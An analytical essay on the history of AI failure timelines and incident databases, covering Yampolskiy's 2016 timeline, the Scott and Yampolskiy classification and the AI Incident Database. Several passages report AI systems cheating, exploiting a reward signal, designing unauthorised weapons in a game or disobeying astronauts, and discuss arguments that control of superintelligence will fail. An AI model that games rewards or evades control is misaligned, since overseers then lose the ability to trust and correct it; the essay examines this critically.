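# From timelines of AI failures to databases of AI harm

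## How other fields record failures, accidents and near misses

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system went wrong or did harm. The main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020; the AIAAIC repository, which Charlie Pownall founded; and the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which the OECD compiles from news reports. All three select events mainly by harm. An older kind of list collected cases where AI failed at its job, whether or not the failure harmed anyone. The main example is a timeline from 2016.

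An example shows how those two approaches differ. Someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and it gives a dose ten times too high. They notice the mistake and ignore the answer. Another person gets the same answer from the same chatbot, takes the dose, and ends up in hospital. An engineer looking for faults would record both cases, but someone counting injuries would record only the second.

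Safety engineers, air accident investigators and computer security specialists all had to decide how to record failures before anyone catalogued those of AI. They chose different approaches, and the AI databases borrowed from them, sometimes changing the meaning of a borrowed term.

### Failure without harm, and harm without failure

The definition of failure used in the AI literature comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies the safety of complex systems. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) draws on her 1995 work to define a failure as the "nonperformance or inability of the system or component to perform its expected function" over a specified time and under specified conditions. A failure is therefore an event, while an error is a static condition that may lead to one. For example, a false statement in a chatbot's training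 data is an error that can remain harmless until a user asks a question that leads the chatbot to repeat it.

This definition doesn't mention injury, so the chatbot failed both times. But it depends on the word "expected", which is less precise for a chatbot than for a pump built to a specification. A chatbot's makers may promise no particular accuracy, and people rely on its answers anyway. For AI, failure therefore has to mean that a system does not do what its makers built it to do or what people expect of it, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

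Leveson defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least "a specified level of loss", so someone has to decide what counts as loss and how much of it makes an event an accident. In her slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, she counts death, injury, property damage and pollution, but also a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a late product launch. Realized harm is a narrower idea that covers only injury, loss or a violation of rights that has actually happened to someone or something.

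Accidents are not just failures that turned out badly, because a computer can cause one while doing exactly what its requirements specify. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did as required. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents were released into the atmosphere.

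The reactor's components all did what their specifications required, but together they produced a hazardous state, so a catalogue of component failures would omit the accident. In everyday life, it is far more common for a part to break without causing any loss, and a catalogue of losses would omit those cases. One can still call the accident a failure of the whole system, since nobody expected the reactor to vent its contents. But inspecting the parts would not settle that judgement, because it depends on what people expected.

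"Hazard" is the usual word for a danger that has not yet caused a loss. Leveson argues that hazards can arise without failures and that many failures create no hazard. The OECD later used the word for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

### The aviation model

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AIID and named civil aviation as one of its two models. McGregor writes that in aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. For example, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly put it out, but an accident if it burns crew members while they are putting it out.

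The official wording is stricter. It comes from Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, and Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI) reproduces it in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*. An accident requires a death or serious injury, damage that affects the aircraft's strength or flight and would normally need major repair, or an aircraft that is missing or completely inaccessible. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), a British guidance document, counts a burn as a serious injury if it is second or third degree or covers more than 5% of the body. The fire in the example would therefore still be an incident if the pilot slightly scorched a finger fighting it, but an accident if the burn were second degree.

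Under the same rules, losing an engine does not count as an accident if the damage is confined to that engine, though Leveson would call it a failure.

Aviation also has a category for near misses, which are events that could easily have caused harm but did not. ICAO calls them serious incidents and notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". The British guidance lists typical cases, including near collisions, attempted landings on closed runways, and all cockpit fires, even those that were extinguished.

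To judge how close an event came to being an accident, Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, look for a credible scenario in which it would have escalated into one, and then assess how effective the remaining defences were. The test carries over well to chatbots. When a user nearly takes ten times the right dose on a chatbot's advice, the failure is a near miss because only the user's doubt prevents an injury. Getting the date of a battle wrong in a pub quiz is also a failure, but it isn't a near miss because there is no credible path to an injury.

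In aviation, an "incident" is an event less serious than an accident, but the AI databases use the word for events in which harm has happened. Some of them also include near misses, which the AIID calls "near harm". The AIID has no separate, higher tier for "AI accidents".

McGregor credits aviation's shared records with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Calculating such a rate requires a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use, and airlines know how many passenger miles they fly. Aviation also has expert investigators who establish the causes of accidents, and operators in the United States must report every accident.

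Leveson also attributes the industry's success to the slow pace of change in airliner designs. The industry investigates each accident and changes the design so that the same cause cannot recur, a method engineers call fly-fix-fly. Because designs change slowly, lessons from last decade's accidents still apply to this decade's aircraft. When manufacturers introduced fly-by-wire controls and electronic cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began making different kinds of mistakes. This is less encouraging for AI, because AI systems change much faster than airliners and are used in all sorts of settings. McGregor designed the AIID to be easy to extend because of this variety of settings, but extending the database does not make old incidents more similar to what happens with new systems.

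### The computer security model

The AIID's other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known security flaw in a computer product its own number. It began in 1999, when security tools and databases had no common way to refer to the same flaw. McGregor counted 141,076 entries in 2020.

The CVE Program records weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited" to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The organisations that issue CVE numbers should assign one to a weakness if they have reasonable evidence that it exists, if it is or will become public, and if the product falls within their scope. If an organisation cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning a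 number.

Those rules also forbid granting or refusing a CVE number solely because a product uses AI. A flaw can get a number before it causes any harm, but it must have a security impact, so the chatbot's bad dose would ordinarily get no number in either version of the example.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a second list, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which includes only weaknesses that attackers have used. According to SecurityWeek, an entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. At one count the catalogue held 1,380 entries, less than 1% of even the 2020 CVE total. That figure doesn't measure the true share of weaknesses that attackers use, because the catalogue leaves out weaknesses whose exploitation went unobserved and those without a clear remedy. But a defender who waited for CISA to list a weakness would have had no warning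 of most of those recorded in CVE.

CVE entries carry no risk scores and are not arranged by a taxonomy, or set of categories. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* treat enumeration and categorization as related but different jobs, and other organisations add the scores and categories. McGregor copied this arrangement for the AIID. The database would supply the reports and a stable number for each incident, and outside groups would supply competing taxonomies.

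CVE records dangers before anything has happened. McGregor did not copy this practice at first, and the AIID began as a collection of events. Two years later, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) adopted this practice too, proposing a separate tier of "issues" for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

### Why the inclusion rule matters

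A catalogue's inclusion rule is the test an event must pass to be listed. The rule determines which questions readers can use the catalogue to answer.

Let *N* be the number of times people use a system, *f* the share of uses in which it fails, and *h* the share of failures that hurt someone. Leave aside accidents like the reactor, where no part failed. A perfect catalogue of harmful failures would then hold

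*H* = *N* × *f* × *h*

entries. Suppose people put a million medical questions to a chatbot in a year, it gets 1% of them wrong, and one wrong answer in a thousand injures somebody. That makes 10,000 failures and 10 injuries. The next year the chatbot is wrong twice as often, but pharmacists have learned to catch half of the dangerous answers. There are now 20,000 failures, and still 10 injuries. Anyone reading the harm catalogue would see a flat line. They could not tell that the system had become less reliable, or that safety now depended on pharmacists staying alert.

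A catalogue of failures alone would have the opposite weakness, because it would show the doubling but not how many people were hurt. To show both, the editors would have to include harmless failures and mark which failures did harm. They would still need *N* from another source.

In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) describe four biases that distort vulnerability counts. They maintained two vulnerability databases and were "sick of hearing about" sloppy research based on their data. Selection bias comes from researchers' choices about what to test and editors' choices about which sources to watch. Publication bias depends on how much of what people find they make public. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and scoring entries. Abstraction bias, a term they coined, comes from differences in what databases count as one vulnerability, so the same ten vulnerabilities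 can get one identifier in one database and ten in another.

In one of their examples, from August 2008, a single researcher with a crude but effective method caused a spike in reports of one type of flaw. In another, a researcher well known for finding holes in industrial control systems stopped publishing them because secrecy gave his new business an advantage. A statistician would have seen a sudden danger in the first case and perhaps a welcome decline in the second, although the software was no better or worse than before.

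On its first day, the AIID recorded the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a single incident, number 3, with 18 reports attached. An air accident investigator would count each crash separately.

Treating a lack of recorded problems as evidence of safety is also dangerous. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of $800 million for the satellite and $433 million for the launcher. According to Leveson, the programme's risk analysis had considered only problems from previous launches. It had rated the way engineers generated the software's constants as low risk because this had never caused trouble before, but it was one of the critical factors in the loss.

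### The older habit of sorting by cause

Long before the AI databases, the computer scientist Peter Neumann collected stories of computers going wrong. The resulting book, *Computer-Related Risks* (1995), treats the sources of risk and their adverse effects in separate sections. Scott and Yampolskiy, who date the work to 1994, reproduce its list of sources, which includes mistaken requirements, flawed design, programming bugs, wiring faults, operator mistakes, deliberate misuse, natural causes and botched upgrades. Such a list is useful for preventing failures because each source needs a different fix, and better testing, for example, will not correct a wrong requirement.

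Neumann's inclusion rule was very loose. His running index, *Illustrative Risks to the Public* (2015), includes both a newspaper crossword that could not handle numbers and a stray bomb that killed three American soldiers in Afghanistan. Short codes before each entry mark both causes and effects. One entry records a near miss in which a Honda's electronic doors trapped a man in an Australian flood and nearly drowned him. Its three-character code marks a potential threat to life, a design flaw, and confusion between human and machine.

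The looseness had drawbacks. Neumann drew mainly on publicly reported cases, knew of others that had never become public, and found the file increasingly laborious to maintain. Nobody could calculate a rate from it. Scott and Yampolskiy objected that, for AI, the list of sources covered hardware too much and software too little.

The first people to keep lists of AI failures worked much as Neumann had, individually and from public reports. By 2020 several such lists were on Google Docs and GitHub. McGregor called them admirable efforts, but each list reflected one person's view of what an AI failure was, and engineers had to page through links to find out whether a particular kind of system had gone wrong before.

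## The 2016 timeline of AI failures and its 2019 classification

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists sixteen failures of AI systems between 1959 and 2016. It argues that as AI becomes more capable, it will fail more often and more seriously, until a single failure might leave no chance of recovery. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His listed coauthor, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is presumably a joke about the software that checked the draft.

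A few months earlier, in an article on the World Economic Forum's website titled *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, Yampolskiy (2016) had given the examples of market crashes caused by trading software, accidents involving self-driving cars, and chatbots that turned racist. All three appear in the timeline.

### Three rules and sixteen entries

Yampolskiy thought that most of the many AI failures reported in the press had other causes on closer inspection, so he kept only failures of the intelligence a system was meant to show. Industrial robots had been killing people for decades, for example, but he did not attribute those deaths to anything intelligent in the robots. He also kept only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and left out failures caused by hacking or other deliberate acts.

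That left sixteen entries, ten of them from 2015 and 2016.

| Year | Failure |
|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver could not solve real-world problems |
| 1982 | Eurisko, a program for making discoveries, discovered how to cheat |
| 1983 | A Soviet early-warning system reported a nuclear attack that was not happening |
| 2010 | Trading software caused a trillion-dollar "flash crash" on the stock market |
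| 2011 | A phone assistant, told "call me an ambulance", began calling its user Ambulance |
| 2013 | Image recognition networks saw objects in patterns of noise |
| 2015 | An automatic email replier wrote inappropriate responses |
| 2015 | A factory robot for grabbing car parts grabbed and killed a man |
| 2015 | Image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas |
| 2015 | A filter for adult content let inappropriate material through |
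| 2016 | Software for predicting reoffending gave racist results |
| 2016 | Computer-controlled characters in a video game designed unauthorised superweapons |
| 2016 | A patrol robot collided with a child |
| 2016 | A Go program of world-champion standard lost a game |
| 2016 | A self-driving car had a fatal accident |
| 2016 | A Twitter chatbot became abusive |

The rules do not mention harm, which is why a lost board game and a misunderstood request can sit beside two deaths.

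Some entries fit the rules badly. Yampolskiy sets aside the deaths from early industrial robots but includes the factory robot of 2015 without explaining what was more intelligent about it. It was also not obviously the first of its kind, since Scott and Yampolskiy later traced fatal accidents with industrial robots back to at least 1984. The flash crash fits badly because the rules were supposed to exclude deliberate acts, and Scott and Yampolskiy blame it partly on computer-mediated malice by traders.

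Excluding deliberate acts probably kept few entries out of the timeline. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) found some malicious intent in only eight of the 92 AIID incidents they reviewed in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. But the exclusion also left out what Yampolskiy's 2016 paper calls the most dangerous type of AI, one that someone has made malevolent on purpose. He predicts in that paper that malevolent incidents will become more numerous and severe, as will failures. The timeline can't support his prediction about malevolent incidents because it leaves out all of them.

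He also divides failures into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. While learning, a system may pick up something that is only correlated with what its designers wanted. In his standard example, a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead. A badly chosen reward can have a similar effect, as when a learning program rode a bicycle in circles around its target. He says little about the performance phase, except that a system can fail for many reasons, and he does not assign the sixteen entries to either phase.

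It would be hard to tell from news reports in which phase a mistake arose, because a system's output usually isn't enough to determine this. Scott and Yampolskiy attribute the gorilla labels to a lack of training data and to implicit bias, so that mistake arose in learning, but users saw it only when the software labeled their photographs.

### The exponential trend

Yampolskiy writes that even after this filtering, the timeline "has an exponential trend". A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double at every stage. His list took 23 years to go from one entry to two, 28 years to reach four, five years to reach eight, and one more year to reach sixteen. These doubling times vary too much for the growth to be exponential. The curve is nearly flat for half a century and then rises steeply in the two years before he published.

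His method of collecting entries would produce this shape even if AI had been failing at a constant rate. He thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people asked for examples mostly think of recent news. Christey and Martin's warnings about selection and publication bias apply fully here.

Keeping only first occurrences makes matters worse, because the timeline then counts kinds of failure rather than individual failures. If a million spam filters blocked a million important emails next year, the timeline would gain at most one entry. The count also depends on how finely the kinds are divided. The email replier and the Twitter chatbot both wrote things they shouldn't have, and the image tagger and the reoffending software both treated black people worse than others. Merging each pair would leave eight recent entries instead of ten. A curator could also produce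 almost any trend by choosing what to include. Yampolskiy says that the list could grow "almost infinitely" depending on that choice, and that at the extreme any bug in software with an "if" statement would qualify.

The timeline also does not record how much people used AI. They used far more of it in 2016 than in 1983, so one would expect more failures even if each system had become more reliable.

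Later versions of the timeline are a better test of the trend than anything in the original. Yampolskiy (2018) published the work in the journal *Foresight* as *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* and called it a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. Neumann's file was much older, but it covered all kinds of computers. In 2020 the website Mind Matters republished the timeline and its argument as *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, now with twenty entries.

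The four additions were a 1977 story-writing program that produced the "wrong" stories, a 2015 medical system that rated patients with asthma as lower risk, a 2016 game-playing agent that exploited its reward signal to win without finishing the course, and a 2016 AI beauty contest judge that marked down dark-skinned contestants. None dates from after 2016, although the text still describes an exponential trend. The original list grew by 60% in its last year, from ten entries to sixteen. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have had about 65 entries by the end of 2019.

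AI systems kept failing after 2016. Scott and Yampolskiy took nearly all their examples from 2016 to 2019, and these fill several pages. The timeline stayed short because its author added little to it, which suggests that its earlier growth also depended a lot on when he was looking for failures.

The 2020 text also says that the timeline implicitly points to events such as the "AI winter", a period when interest in AI and funding for it fell sharply. The entries do have a gap between 1983 and 2010. But if the AI winter explains that gap, the number of entries depends on how much AI people were building and using, and is little evidence of how dangerous each system was.

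In 2016 Yampolskiy said only that most reported failures had "other causes". The 2020 version adds examples of these causes, such as bugs in code and mistakes in design. Read strictly, excluding failures caused by design mistakes would remove much of the timeline. Scott and Yampolskiy trace the factory robot, the gorilla labels and the flash crash at least partly to the design stage, and the game-playing agent, new in 2020, won its reward because somebody had designed the reward badly. It is hard to see what would count as a pure failure of intelligence if every design mistake were excluded.

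Of all the entries, the false nuclear alarm came closest to a catastrophe. It is the third or fourth oldest, depending on the version, and no entry from 2015 or 2016 was comparably serious.

### The argument from small failures to a catastrophe

The trend could be an illusion and the rest of the argument might still stand. Yampolskiy distinguishes narrow AI, which can do one sort of task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could switch between tasks as people do, and from a superintelligence that would surpass people. He then argues as follows:

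1. An AI designed to do some task X will eventually fail to do X.
2. An AGI can do everything that narrow AIs do, so it will have all their failures, along with failures from combining them and entirely new "superfailures".
3. A single failure of a superintelligence may be a catastrophe from which nobody can recover.

Yampolskiy admits that the claim about X may seem trivial. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is

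1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which approaches 1 as *N* grows, however small *p* is. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses, and a 99% chance in five million. For software with millions of users, "eventually" can mean this week.

But *p* can fall over time, because engineers fix faults. If a system has a 10% chance of failing in its first year and its makers halve the risk every year after that, the chance that it ever fails is only about 19%, even if it runs forever. So eventual failure is certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough, and the timeline has no data on how fast it shrinks.

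The triumphs of AI that Yampolskiy lists before the failures include a possible counterexample. In 2007 computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers, which means nobody can beat them. The computer running the program can still break down, and he counts hardware faults among the reasons no program is safe. But a hardware fault is not a failure of intelligence, so by his own rules it would not belong on the timeline.

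How long "eventually" takes also matters. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. If the holes keep moving, they will eventually line up. But they also quote the safety researchers Shrivastava and colleagues, who reply that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait may be far longer than the system's life. A dam with a 1 in 100,000 chance of bursting in any year is bound to burst if it stands forever, but if its owners plan to take it down after a century, the risk is about 0.1%.

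Researchers have since measured something close to the claim about X. The evaluation group METR tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, and sorted the tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of the results in which the agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute's worth of human work. If *h* is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

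*S* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks, and one in sixteen four-hour tasks.

The model also predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its horizon. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% length was only a sixth to a quarter of the horizon, so the agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk would imply. Ord has since changed his mind and thinks the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the data can't settle the matter, because tasks also differ in difficulty. An agent's risk might be constant within each task but higher on some tasks than on others. The longer tasks it completes would then be mostly easy ones, and its overall risk would seem to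 fall with length. Running the same task many times could distinguish the two explanations.

The disagreement matters little for Yampolskiy's argument, because the chance of success goes to zero as tasks get longer whether the risk is constant or falls in the way these analyses describe. For any such agent there is therefore some X long enough that it will almost certainly fail. But he did not allow for the possibility that this length would increase as agents improved. In METR's 2025 data the horizon doubled about every 207 days, so tasks that one generation of agents failed at became routine for a later one.

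The step from narrow AI to AGI is weaker. A general system may do everything that a hundred narrow ones can without inheriting their defects, because many failures come from how engineers built a particular system. The phone assistant of 2011 misinterpreted "call me an ambulance", while a present-day chatbot interprets it correctly, even though it can do far more. Yampolskiy's own example of general intelligence also counts against this step. He describes a person who can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter, learning each job as needed. Such a person doesn't fail in all the ways that separate cooking, driving and babysitting machines would.

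His argument about combinations is stronger. A system with 10 abilities has 45 pairs of abilities that could interact badly, and one with 100 has 4,950. Williams and Yampolskiy support this argument with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow held that when a system's parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one quickly spreads to others, some accidents are unavoidable and the operators will not understand them as they happen. Williams and Yampolskiy's paper also describes organisations that run complex, dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident, by training constantly and letting the people on the spot make decisions. So complexity makes accidents more likely, but how much more depends on the organisation running the system.

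Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) give a better argument for the same conclusion. They argue that people will give more complex systems larger tasks, and that failures at larger tasks matter more. A program today might write a joke that isn't funny, a later one might hire the wrong people, and one after that might fail to protect a national power grid from attack. This argument depends only on people continuing to trust AI with more, which they have strong commercial reasons to do. It doesn't require an AGI to inherit the failures of joke-writing software.

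### One chance

In the claim about X, "failure" includes an unfunny joke, but in the claim about a single unrecoverable failure it means that the safety measures around a superintelligence have stopped working. Yampolskiy connects the two senses with what he calls the Fundamental Theorem of Security: "Every security system will eventually fail". He writes that when ordinary computer security fails, the damage is usually tolerable and the defenders get another chance. With a superintelligence there would be only one chance, so AI safety has to aim for zero successful attacks, a goal he considers impossible.

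He supports the theorem with a long list of picked locks, prison escapes, robbed bank vaults and hijacked aircraft, and with the assertion that no safety or security measure in history has held for ever, but he doesn't prove it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the theorem as the Fundamental Thesis of Security, which is a fairer name. The most alarming part of the argument therefore depends more on these security breaches than on the sixteen AI failures, few of which involved a security system.

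Yampolskiy also considers only two outcomes, that people control a superintelligence or that they don't. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the process into four stages. Something has to go wrong, the effects have to spread, the barriers in their way have to fail, and people have to lose any realistic means of recovery. They insist that each stage needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not support the others. If Yampolskiy is right that failure is inevitable, the chance of something going wrong is 100%, but the chances of the later stages are still unknown, and a timeline of failures does not help to estimate them.

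Accepting the argument in full also has the odd consequence that safety measures could do harm. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would only fall from a greater height. They apply the same reasoning to AI. If an AI system is certain to fail, if its failure will be worse the more powerful it is, and if safety measures postpone the failure until it is more powerful, then safety measures do harm. The first two premises are very nearly Yampolskiy's.

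Cappelen and his co-authors present this argument as a puzzle, and most readers will want to reject a premise. One could hold that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, as in the system whose risk halves every year. One could also deny that failure is all or nothing, and try to limit the damage when it comes. A third reply considers what happens after the first disaster, for example what people might learn from it. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt all three, pointing out that safety measures depend on fallible people and that each further step towards perfection is harder than the last. But by "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. None of the sixteen entries comes close to that number, so the timeline can't show that such a failure is certain.

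Yampolskiy introduces his list of AI failures with the saying that those who cannot learn from history are doomed to repeat it, but he also writes that with AGI, learning from failure "is not an option". Both can be true if people learn from the failures of weaker systems before they build a superintelligence. That works only if weaker systems fail in similar ways to a superintelligence, and he says very little about why they would.

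### What a lost game of Go can show

The lost game of Go seems to be the entry least related to catastrophe, since the loss put nobody in danger. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and lost the other. Yampolskiy counts the program's success among the triumphs of AI and its defeat among the failures.

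AlphaGo's loss, then, is not a near miss or even a precursor, which is an event that shows one or more of the steps a serious accident would need. Still, the best defence of the timeline starts from cases like this one. AlphaGo was among the strongest Go players in the world and could still lose, because being very good on average is different from being reliable every time. If a single failure could be fatal, a system needs to be reliable every time, and people who judge it by its average results will overestimate its safety. A harmless failure can illustrate this as well as a deadly one, because the point is about reliability in general. METR has measured the same kind of gap, between tasks that agents complete half the time and tasks they complete 80% of the time.

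The timeline also did reasonably well as a source of modest predictions. From the claim about X, Yampolskiy derived eight forecasts, including that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways real doctors would not, and that software for screening employees would be systematically biased. By 2019, Scott and Yampolskiy reported that IBM's Watson had recommended unsafe cancer treatments and that Amazon's hiring AI had turned out to be sexist. Neither forecast was very daring, but many companies bought such systems as if these failures could not have been predicted. The timeline was useful to buyers because it taught them to ask how a new product would fail at its purpose, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

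### Scott and Yampolskiy's four dimensions

Three years later, Scott and Yampolskiy published their classification in *Delphi*, a journal about emerging technologies. They hoped that sorting failures would help people choose the right response to each and assess risks during development. They sorted failures along four dimensions instead of on a timeline, which was no longer much use because nearly all their examples came from the same few years.

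| Dimension | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The kind of effect, and the level at which it falls | Physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural; on individuals, corporations or communities |
| Agency | How far people intended the failure | Accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious |
| Preventability | How hard it would have been to prevent | Trivially preventable, preventable with some difficulty, preventable with great difficulty, unpreventable |
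| Lifecycle stage | When the problem entered the product | Concept, design, development, testing, operation, decommissioning |

Scott and Yampolskiy give each category a short code. One of their cases is the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while driving itself. Its software had dismissed her as a false alarm, because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. They code the case CIP for a physical consequence to an individual, AN for negligent, PS for preventable with some difficulty, and LT for a problem that originated in testing. In their scheme, a negligent failure is one that nobody foresaw but somebody could have.

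The 2019 classification gives the phone assistant that called its user Ambulance the codes CIP, AA, PS, LE. It classes the failure as accidental rather than negligent, and as arising in development rather than testing. But the code for its consequences is the same as for the pedestrian's death. Physical consequences are defined as anything from inconvenience to loss of life, and no code records how severe they were or how many people they affected. "Individual" can mean one person or the whole human race. The table now had a column for harm, but nobody could use it to identify the serious cases.

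The codes for agency are also ambiguous. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and they treat preventability as a separate matter. For example, a typo in a video game's code made an opponent much too easy to beat, and they describe it as both accidental and trivially preventable. This combination is strange, because if anyone could have caught the typo, somebody could reasonably have foreseen it. They also code the flash crash as both accidental and malicious, presumably because different people contributed to it in different ways. They acknowledge that their judgements of agency and preventability are partly subjective, and they report no test of whether two people would assign the same codes.

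The 2019 classification drops all three of the 2016 inclusion rules. Because people keep changing what they call AI, it casts "a wide net" that includes software merely close to AI. Its examples include the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, a flaw in Intel's chips, and a digital currency exchange that lost $137 million when the only person who knew the master password died. It lists repeated face recognition mistakes, not just the first. It also includes deliberate acts, such as hacking hire scooters to display obscene messages or fooling a Domino's Pizza app with fake pictures of pizza.

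Scott and Yampolskiy kept harmless and funny failures in their classification, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that spread dog mess all over a house and a road sign in Wales whose Welsh text meant "I am not in the office at the moment." They thought that laughter could hide a real risk. When a robot with a smiling face stopped obeying astronauts on the International Space Station, they noted that the irresistible comparison to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, distracted from the danger of a computer failing on a space station.

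The 2019 classification also includes fictional failures. The *Terminator* films receive nearly every consequence code. The film *Her*, in which virtual assistants form intimate relationships with many people, gets the codes for an emotional consequence, an accident, great difficulty of prevention and a fault in design. Most of the people concerned end up better off, but under the classification consequences need not be negative. Because it includes fiction, the scheme can cover dangers that nobody has met yet, unlike a record of past injuries. It also means that counting the entries would be pointless, since anyone could raise the total by adding another film.

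One group of entries fits neither the definition of failure that Scott and Yampolskiy took from Leveson nor Yampolskiy's timeline. In China, AI blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media. This software has not failed under Leveson's definition, and Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that it does exactly what its operators intend. They call it a failure anyway, because many western observers would consider its effects socially harmful.

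## The AI Incident Database and its test of harm

Sean McGregor, a machine learning engineer, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that AI systems were already doing harm, and that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. He started with help from the Partnership on AI. Technology companies fund the Partnership and share its board with civil society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit McGregor helped found, now runs the database.

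The database opened with more than 1,000 reports, many of them from personal lists. In the founding paper, McGregor thanks Yampolskiy, Catherine Olsson, Sam Yoon, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall for the incidents they had collected. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, also credits a team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Zachary Arnold, a member of that team, helped write the first inclusion criteria.

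The founding paper credits incident 1 to Yampolskiy. It concerns YouTube Kids, an app whose filters and recommendations showed children disturbing videos. The database dates it to May 2015, so it is very probably the timeline's 2015 entry about an adult-content filter that let inappropriate material through. The entry took up one line in the timeline, while the database has 14 reports on the incident and names YouTube as the alleged developer and deployer and minors as the harmed party. CSET later classified the incident and entered the type of AI failure as "Unknown/unclear".

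McGregor complained that the personal lists were incomplete and hard to search, that they gave incidents no stable numbers for other people to cite or build on, and that each list reflected one person's view. The AIID fixed the searching and the numbering but has had less success with the last complaint. According to its *About* page, lead editor Daniel Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor, Khoa Lam, has contributed 93. The page lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, which makes a written inclusion rule more important.

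McGregor wanted people to use the database to find out what can go wrong when someone deploys a system. An engineer working on a self-driving car could look up incident 36, in which a Chinese system shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. A social network planning to translate posts automatically could find incident 72, in which software translated "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested the person who posted it. For these readers, a record of what happened to people after a product left the laboratory is more useful than a list of every malfunction inside one.

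### From failures to alleged harms

The founding paper defines incidents only in passing, as "intelligent system failures experienced in the real world". Journalists understood the project the same way, and Vice's *This Database Is Finally Holding AI Accountable* described a platform for compiling AI failures so they wouldn't happen again. Soon after the launch, Partnership on AI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail* described the contents as "AI failures that caused harms or near-harms", which would require both a failure and a harm or near-harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives McGregor's early definition as a situation in which AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm, with no mention of failure.

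Nobody seems to have worried about the difference at the time. The launch announcement gave three examples that pass both tests: the 2010 flash crash, a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, and a wrongful arrest after a face recognition mistake.

By 2022, McGregor, Paeth and Lam had defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". They also described the database as having launched in 2020 as a collection of harms and near harms, although its founding paper had called them failures. Editors have since specified that the harm must be to people, property or the environment, but the definition is otherwise unchanged.

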